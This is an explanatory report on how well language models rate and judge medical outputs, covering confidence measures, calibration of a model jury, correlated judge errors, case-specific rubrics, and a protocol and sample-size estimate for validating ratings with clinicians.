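Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of the answers that all ten physicians had rated. It abstained on none of the 19,000 answers in the benchmark, so a system that sent only abstentions to a physician would have caught none of its errors. The two judges that abstained most were the least accurate.

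The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Raters were told to abstain only if they lacked the medical expertise to judge an answer. Most of the physicians worked in neurology departments, so they had good reason to abstain on questions from other fields, whereas models learn from text about every specialty. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Abstaining is useful when a rater would otherwise have rated the answer wrongly, but nobody checked whether raters abstained on those answers.

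Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct option from each exam question and added "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" to make abstaining the right choice. GPT-5 chose it only 19.2% of the time and GPT-4o 38.2%. However, this change doesn't remove any clinical information. If a question fully describes a patient but the best treatment is missing from the list, "insufficient information" isn't literally true, and a model might reasonably pick the next best treatment.

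GPT-5's confidence was more informative than its choices. It fell from 80.9% on the original questions to 69.1% on the altered ones, and only about 23% of GPT-5's wrong choices had high confidence, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. A system that used GPT-5's confidence could have caught many cases where GPT-5 should have abstained but didn't.

The same study also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, without removing any details. Accuracy and confidence both barely changed. The researchers treat the small change in confidence as a failure, but lowering GPT-5's confidence would have made its calibration worse.

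### Token probabilities

A developer can get a confidence score from the model's calculations instead of asking the model for one. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If it answers "B", the probability it assigned to "B" can serve as its confidence.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for nine older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on 2,522 US licensing-exam questions. Token probabilities did better for every model, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. With the best cut-off for each method, GPT-4o was right on 98% of the answers above the token-probability cut-off and 66% of those below it, compared with 95% and 79%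 for stated confidence. The researchers chose the cut-offs on the same questions, so these percentages probably make both methods look slightly better than they are.

Token probabilities don't always reveal errors better than stated confidence does. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) cites earlier work on factual questions in which stated confidence often did better for models trained on human feedback. On questions from mainland China, token probabilities had AUCs below 0.6 for two of the smaller models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct option, GPT-4o's average token probability was 88.3%, no lower than its stated confidence of 86.3%.

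The method may suit tags better than free text, because a tag such as "high" is often a single token. Its probability shows how close the model came to writing "medium". But the probability measures only confidence in the tag, given the finding the model has already written, so the invented pneumothorax would probably get "high" with a probability near 1.

For a whole finding, the probability also depends on the wording. A model that could equally well write "fluid around the lung" or "pleural effusion" divides the probability between them. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that the chance that a model writes "pneumonia" next is not the same as the chance that the patient has pneumonia.

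Many companies also don't provide these probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues couldn't test Claude or Gemini for this reason, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues couldn't obtain the probabilities for GPT-5.

### Repeated sampling

A developer can ask any model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. This costs more because each sample needs its own call. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* cites earlier work on open-ended clinical scenarios in which repeated sampling had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.79. This is moderate discrimination, and probably better than that of most stated confidence on similar questions.

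A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* estimated models' confidence by sampling their answers repeatedly on clinical problems they often got wrong. The best-performing models it tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were still overconfident, and smaller models were even more overconfident.

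In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which used questions outside medicine, all three additional samples agreed with four of nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and two of eight from Claude Sonnet. Agreement between samples had a lower AUC (0.765 and 0.790) than stated confidence, so repeated sampling isn't always the better method, though the ranking is uncertain with so few errors.

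Repeated sampling would probably have done little to reveal errors in the haemorrhage study, because GPT-5.5 nearly always put a patient in the same risk category on all three runs (kappa 0.887), even though many of its predictions were wrong. On AcuityBench's ambiguous cases, models' repeated answers also varied less than physicians' judgements, so agreement between samples can hide disagreement among physicians about how urgent a case is.

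When a model lists findings, repeated sampling should work best for catching invented ones that vary from run to run. If "right tension pneumothorax" appears in only one of ten lists, someone should check it against the record. A finding that appears in all ten could still be wrong, because the model may have misread the same line of the report each time.

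## How can such ratings be validated and corrected before use?

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 in which a language model judged medical output. Its summary of how well the judges matched human experts draws on 13 studies that report raw agreement, 10 that report kappa and 13 that report a correlation. These make up at most 36 of the 134 studies. Some of the others used different measures, so the number with any human comparison is probably higher.

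| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Judges did best on narrow questions. Raw agreement was 0.89 when they checked single statements in hospital summaries against the record, but 0.73 when they rated counselling answers. The task closest to severity tagging was grading clinical risk on four levels, where kappa was 0.67. Measured agreement also depends heavily on the reference chosen. One judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority of experts on only 51%.

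Two other results show that a judge's agreement with clinicians depends on what it rates. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted a model's answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians on 93.1% of the answers (kappa 0.852). In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a judge rated answers about eye problems. It agreed with a senior ophthalmologist more closely than a resident did on accuracy (kappa 0.788 versus 0.664) but less closely on completeness (0.436 versus 0.572), which fits the evidence that judges miss omissions.

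A smaller review of 49 studies, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), found large gaps in how researchers test judges. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the rest used a median of three. Thirty-six didn't test for any kind of bias. None tested whether a judge's ratings distinguish minor errors from dangerous ones or stay the same over time. The review's search ended in January 2026, before Fox and colleagues published their severity rubric.

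### The summary judge

The best-known positive result comes from *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which tested ratings of patient-record summaries. GPT-4o, Mixtral 8×7B and Llama 3 8B wrote 200 summaries, each covering a patient's last three to five visits, and seven physicians rated them on nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. OpenAI's o3-mini then rated the 40 summaries in the test set, using the same notes and rubric as the physicians plus five worked examples. o3-mini had written none of the summaries, though OpenAI also makes GPT-4o.

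The researchers ran o3-mini seven times and compared its median ratings with the physicians' medians. The intraclass correlation was 0.818 (95% CI 0.772 to 0.854), which means that roughly 82% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the items rated rather than from disagreement between the raters.

The researchers used a version that describes how reliable the ratings would be if one averaged the two sources together. That is always higher than the agreement between the two sources:

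ICC_average = k × ICC_single / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC_single)

With two sources (k = 2), an average of 0.818 corresponds to a single-source value of 0.69, close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.677 that the researchers also report. This version of the statistic also does not account for consistent differences in strictness, and o3-mini usually gave the same rating as the physicians or one point more.

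The width of the confidence interval suggests that the calculation pooled about 320 ratings of separate qualities instead of treating each of the 40 summaries as one unit. If so, o3-mini could have reached some of its agreement just by giving high scores to the qualities that tend to score high in every summary.

It is still a good result for a judge that costs 5 cents and takes 22 seconds per summary, when a physician takes about ten minutes. But the nine qualities did not include urgency or severity, and a judge with a good overall coefficient can still get many ratings wrong. In the *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, open-weight judges rated German summaries on similar qualities, and many agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Yet replacing the experts with one of the better judges changed 57.2% of the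 ratings. When an accuracy rating on a medical report changed, the judge usually rated the report as more accurate than the experts had.

### Calibrating a jury

If a judge is consistently too strict or too lenient, clinicians' ratings of a sample can correct it. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, did this for a "jury" of three models, using 300 cases from South African public hospitals. The procedure had five steps:

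1. Panels of two internal medicine physicians or two paediatricians studied each case and agreed on a diagnosis. They then scored 330 other diagnoses of these cases, 300 from language models and 30 from the hospitals' own doctors. The scores ran from 1 to 5 for the main diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and the patient's safety.
2. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored the same diagnoses. Their prompt gave the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer.
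3. The researchers fitted a curve that converts each juror's score into the score a panel would be expected to give. With three jurors and four kinds of score, this took 12 curves.
4. They averaged the three jurors' corrected scores.
5. They tested the curves by fitting them on four fifths of the data and applying them to the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test.

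The third step used isotonic regression, which looks for the function f that minimises

Σ (p_i − f(s_i))², subject to f(1) ≤ f(2) ≤ f(3) ≤ f(4) ≤ f(5)

where s_i is the juror's score for diagnosis i and p_i is the panel's. In practice, f is the panel's average score at each of the juror's levels. If the averages fall anywhere as the juror's score rises, the method merges the neighbouring levels. Here is a constructed example with 100 diagnoses:

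| Juror's score | Diagnoses | Panel's average score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

On average, the panel scored the juror's 2s slightly higher than its 3s, so the method assigns both levels their combined average of 3.0. It also corrects overstatement in the most severe ratings, because it estimates the expected true score at each level directly from the data, without assuming a normal distribution.

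The uncorrected jury was too strict by about a point, and calibration fixed that.

| | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after | Safety, before | Safety, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall against the panels | 0.89 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Typical error (root mean square) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Rank correlation with the panels | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

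Calibration barely changed the rank correlations, because it uses a rising curve, which can't reverse the order of two scores from the same juror. The safety scores still had a large error after correction. If their ordinary correlation is also about 0.51, they are only about 14% closer to the panels' scores than they would be if every diagnosis got the average safety score.

The three models used as jurors had also written 142 of the 330 diagnoses, so each rated some of its own work. Rouillard and colleagues found that jurors scored diagnoses from their own company at most 0.041 points higher on average, a difference not distinguishable from zero. By contrast, studies where models rank one another's answers have found strong self-preference. The jurors may have shown less favouritism because their prompt included the correct answer. The estimate also averages over the three jurors, so if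 one scored its own company's diagnoses too high and another scored its own company's too low, the two biases could cancel out.

The paper concludes that the calibrated jury matched or outperformed a second set of physician panels, but the comparison has three weaknesses. The second panels rescored only 30 diagnoses, and they didn't have the full case records that the first panels had used. The researchers had also adjusted the jury's scores, but not the second panels' scores, to match the first panels, which gave the jury an advantage on any measure that depends on how strictly a rater scores.

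The mix of cases was also unusual. The researchers chose 54% of them because every model they tested had disagreed with the hospital's diagnosis. A curve fitted to such difficult cases may be wrong for ordinary ones.

Calibrating a model's tags on its own findings would mean replacing each tag with the rate clinicians found at that level, such as "55% of findings tagged high were urgent". This would help anyone setting an alert threshold, but it can't separate two findings with the same tag, so the invented tension pneumothorax would get the same corrected value as a real one.

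### Why averaging doesn't remove shared errors

Suppose k jurors rate a finding, each juror's error has variance σ², and any two jurors' errors have a correlation of r. The error of their average has variance

σ² × (r + (1 − r) / k)

If the jurors' errors are independent, their correlation r is 0, and averaging three jurors' ratings cuts the error variance to a third of a single juror's. If r is 0.9, averaging three ratings leaves 93% of the variance, and adding more jurors cannot bring it below 90%.

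The calibrated jurors seem to share most of their errors, so averaging their scores helps little. On safety, the individual jurors' typical errors were 1.34, 1.36 and 1.40, and the average of all three was off by 1.33. That implies a correlation of about 0.9 between their errors. Some of this correlation comes from the panels, because a mistake in the panel's score makes all three jurors look wrong together. In one case, the panel marked a diagnosis down for leaving out tuberculosis, which was on the list.

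The jurors' most serious mistakes also overlapped. The researchers counted a severe error when a juror scored a diagnosis at least three points higher than a panel that had given it a safety score of 1 or 2. The jurors made such errors on 3.2% to 7.4% of the dangerous diagnoses. A majority made the same severe error on about 5%, compared with the fewer than 1% expected if their errors had been independent.

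One of these cases was a stroke in a young patient, which the panel thought needed different treatment from a stroke in an older patient. The jurors' prompt didn't include the patient's age. A fourth juror with the same prompt would also have lacked that information, even if it had been trained differently.

The second physician panels made severe errors on 16.7% of the dangerous diagnoses they rescored, compared with 4.2% for the jury, but the panels' figure comes from only one or two errors. The jury's figure comes from its scores before calibration, which were about a point too strict. Raising those scores could turn some near misses into severe errors.

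Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend using models from several companies, which should make errors less similar, but the measured benefit varies. Li, Li and colleagues note that groups of judges are among those that agree best with experts, but the groups also had different tasks from the single judges. In the German audit, combining models brought no clear gain. In the summary study, several copies of o3-mini discussed each summary and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.768, slightly below the 0.818 for o3-mini alone. In one discussion, both scoring copies praised a summary's chronological order and gave it a 5, while the physicians' median score was 3.

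### Rubrics written for each case

Clinicians can instead define in advance what a good output for a particular patient must contain. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians did this for 823 cases, most of them segments of real consultations. The notes came from an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical, which funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

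For each case, two clinicians separately compared three to five versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a list of weighted criteria. A language model then scored how well a note met each criterion:

score = 100 × Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is the weight of criterion i and s_i is a number from 0 to 1. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score in three runs was higher than the worst note's highest score. The typical gap between the two notes was 83 points, which is partly a result of this rule. A more telling figure is that only just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Clinicians evidently find it hard to turn a preference into criteria that a model can apply.

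The researchers then used the rubrics to rank ten notes per case. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of notes that two rubrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The median tau between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.38 to 0.57, depending on the version of the scribe. A tau of 0.42 means that, ignoring ties, the two rubrics put about 71% of pairs in the same order.

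OpenAI's o3 also wrote a rubric for each case. Each cost about 2 cents, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. For the first four versions of the scribe, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics less well than the clinicians' agreed with each other. For the last three, o3's agreed at least as well. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to better notes, which are harder to rank because most of them score near the maximum, and partly to improvement in the model's rubrics. The second explanation is doubtful because o3 seems to have written only one set of 823 rubrics, in which case only the notes changed.

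Case-specific rubrics work well for comparing versions of a system because a hospital can reuse them each time. A hospital can't use them to rate a finding about a new patient, because nobody has written a rubric for that case. Judging against a reference answer has the same limitation. The jury relied on the panels' diagnoses, and in a second test by Croxford and colleagues, o3-mini had experts' lists of the correct diagnoses when it rated 31 summaries of patients' problems (intraclass correlation 0.710). A reference answer doesn't guarantee good judging either, as small judge models have accepted many wrong diagnoses even when given the correct one.

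| Remedy | What it requires | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A few hundred outputs rated by clinicians | Consistent strictness or leniency | Wrong order; differences between findings with the same tag |
| Several model families | A call to each model for every output | Errors particular to one model | Errors the models share |
| Reference answer | A clinician's answer for each case | Gaps in the judge's knowledge of the case | New patients |
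| Case-specific rubric | About 18 minutes of a clinician's time per rubric | Vague definitions of quality | New patients; disagreement between clinicians |

General written rules take less work to write than case-specific ones, but they don't always help. In the German audit, adding detailed rules for each quality being rated made every judge's scores less accurate, while adding rated examples improved the scores of about half of the judges. For omissions, checking one fact at a time works better than any remedy in the table.

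### A validation protocol

None of these remedies removes the need to test the ratings on the outputs that the hospital will actually use. A reasonable test has six steps:

1. Run the model on real cases without showing clinicians its output or letting it affect care. Draw a random sample of its findings, including the ones it rated harmless.
2. Have at least two clinicians rate each finding independently, without seeing the model's tags. They should judge separately whether the record supports the finding, how urgent it would be if true, and how much harm it could do if wrong.
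3. Report the results for each urgency level separately, with over-triage and under-triage.
4. Compare the tags with a simple baseline.
5. Choose any threshold or calibration curve on one part of the sample and test it on the rest.
6. Repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the type of record changes.

The tags are hidden because a clinician who sees "high" first may look for reasons to agree. The three separate questions in the second step are meant to catch invented findings such as the tension pneumothorax, which a check of the urgency tag alone would miss because that tag is correct.

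Developers can't tell how many emergencies a model missed unless the review includes findings it rated harmless, even though nearly all of those will be harmless. Suppose a model tags 100 of 2,000 findings urgent and clinicians agree with 60. The model caught 76% of the urgent findings if 1% of the other 1,900 are urgent, but only 51% if 3% are. A review of only the 100 urgent tags would give the same result in both cases.

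The baseline should be simple enough to program in an afternoon. One option is a table that gives each type of finding a fixed urgency, so that every pneumothorax is "high" and every small effusion is "medium". If the table matches the clinicians' ratings as well as the model does, the model's tags add no information about the patient beyond the name of the finding. Another option is to give every finding the most common tag.

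Updates can change ratings abruptly. In the study by Shah and colleagues, the scribe's median score stayed between 83% and 84% for four versions, then rose to 95% when the company switched to newer models. A hospital would want to know about a change of that size in either direction. For tools whose output a person always checks, Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend recalibrating the judge every quarter.

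Retesting takes more work when a model rates its own findings. Replacing the model changes both the findings and the model's ratings, so clinicians' ratings of the old findings no longer apply. Having clinicians also list the findings in each source record, with the urgency of each, would therefore help, because those lists remain valid whichever model reads the record.

### How many outputs clinicians need to rate

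The number depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the model's sensitivity, which is the share of true emergencies that it tags as emergencies. To estimate a sensitivity p to within d on either side with 95% confidence, the approximate number of emergencies is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 139 true emergencies. If 5% of outputs are emergencies, clinicians would have to rate about 2,780 random outputs (139 / 0.05) to find that many. With only 20 emergencies, the margin would be about 13 points either way, so the model could be catching nearly all emergencies or missing almost a quarter of them.

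One clinician would take about 93 hours to go through 2,780 outputs at two minutes each. This would cost about $9,300 at the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues used in their cost estimates, and twice as much if two clinicians each went through every output. To get the same precision for each further level of urgency, the hospital would need a similar number of true cases at that level.

Sampling more heavily from the findings tagged urgent saves little review work. Suppose the model tags 8% of outputs as emergencies, including 90% of the real ones. Only about 1 in 185 of the remaining outputs is then a missed emergency, and the estimate depends mostly on how many of these missed emergencies the clinicians happen to find. Reaching the same precision would still take about 200 outputs tagged as emergencies and 2,400 others.

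A hospital can reduce the work of checking a model's ratings by using information that doesn't come from the model, such as which patients went to intensive care or which reports led a radiologist to phone a colleague. Clinicians could review all the outputs for those patients and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to match the full set. The random sample is still necessary because the other information will miss some emergencies.
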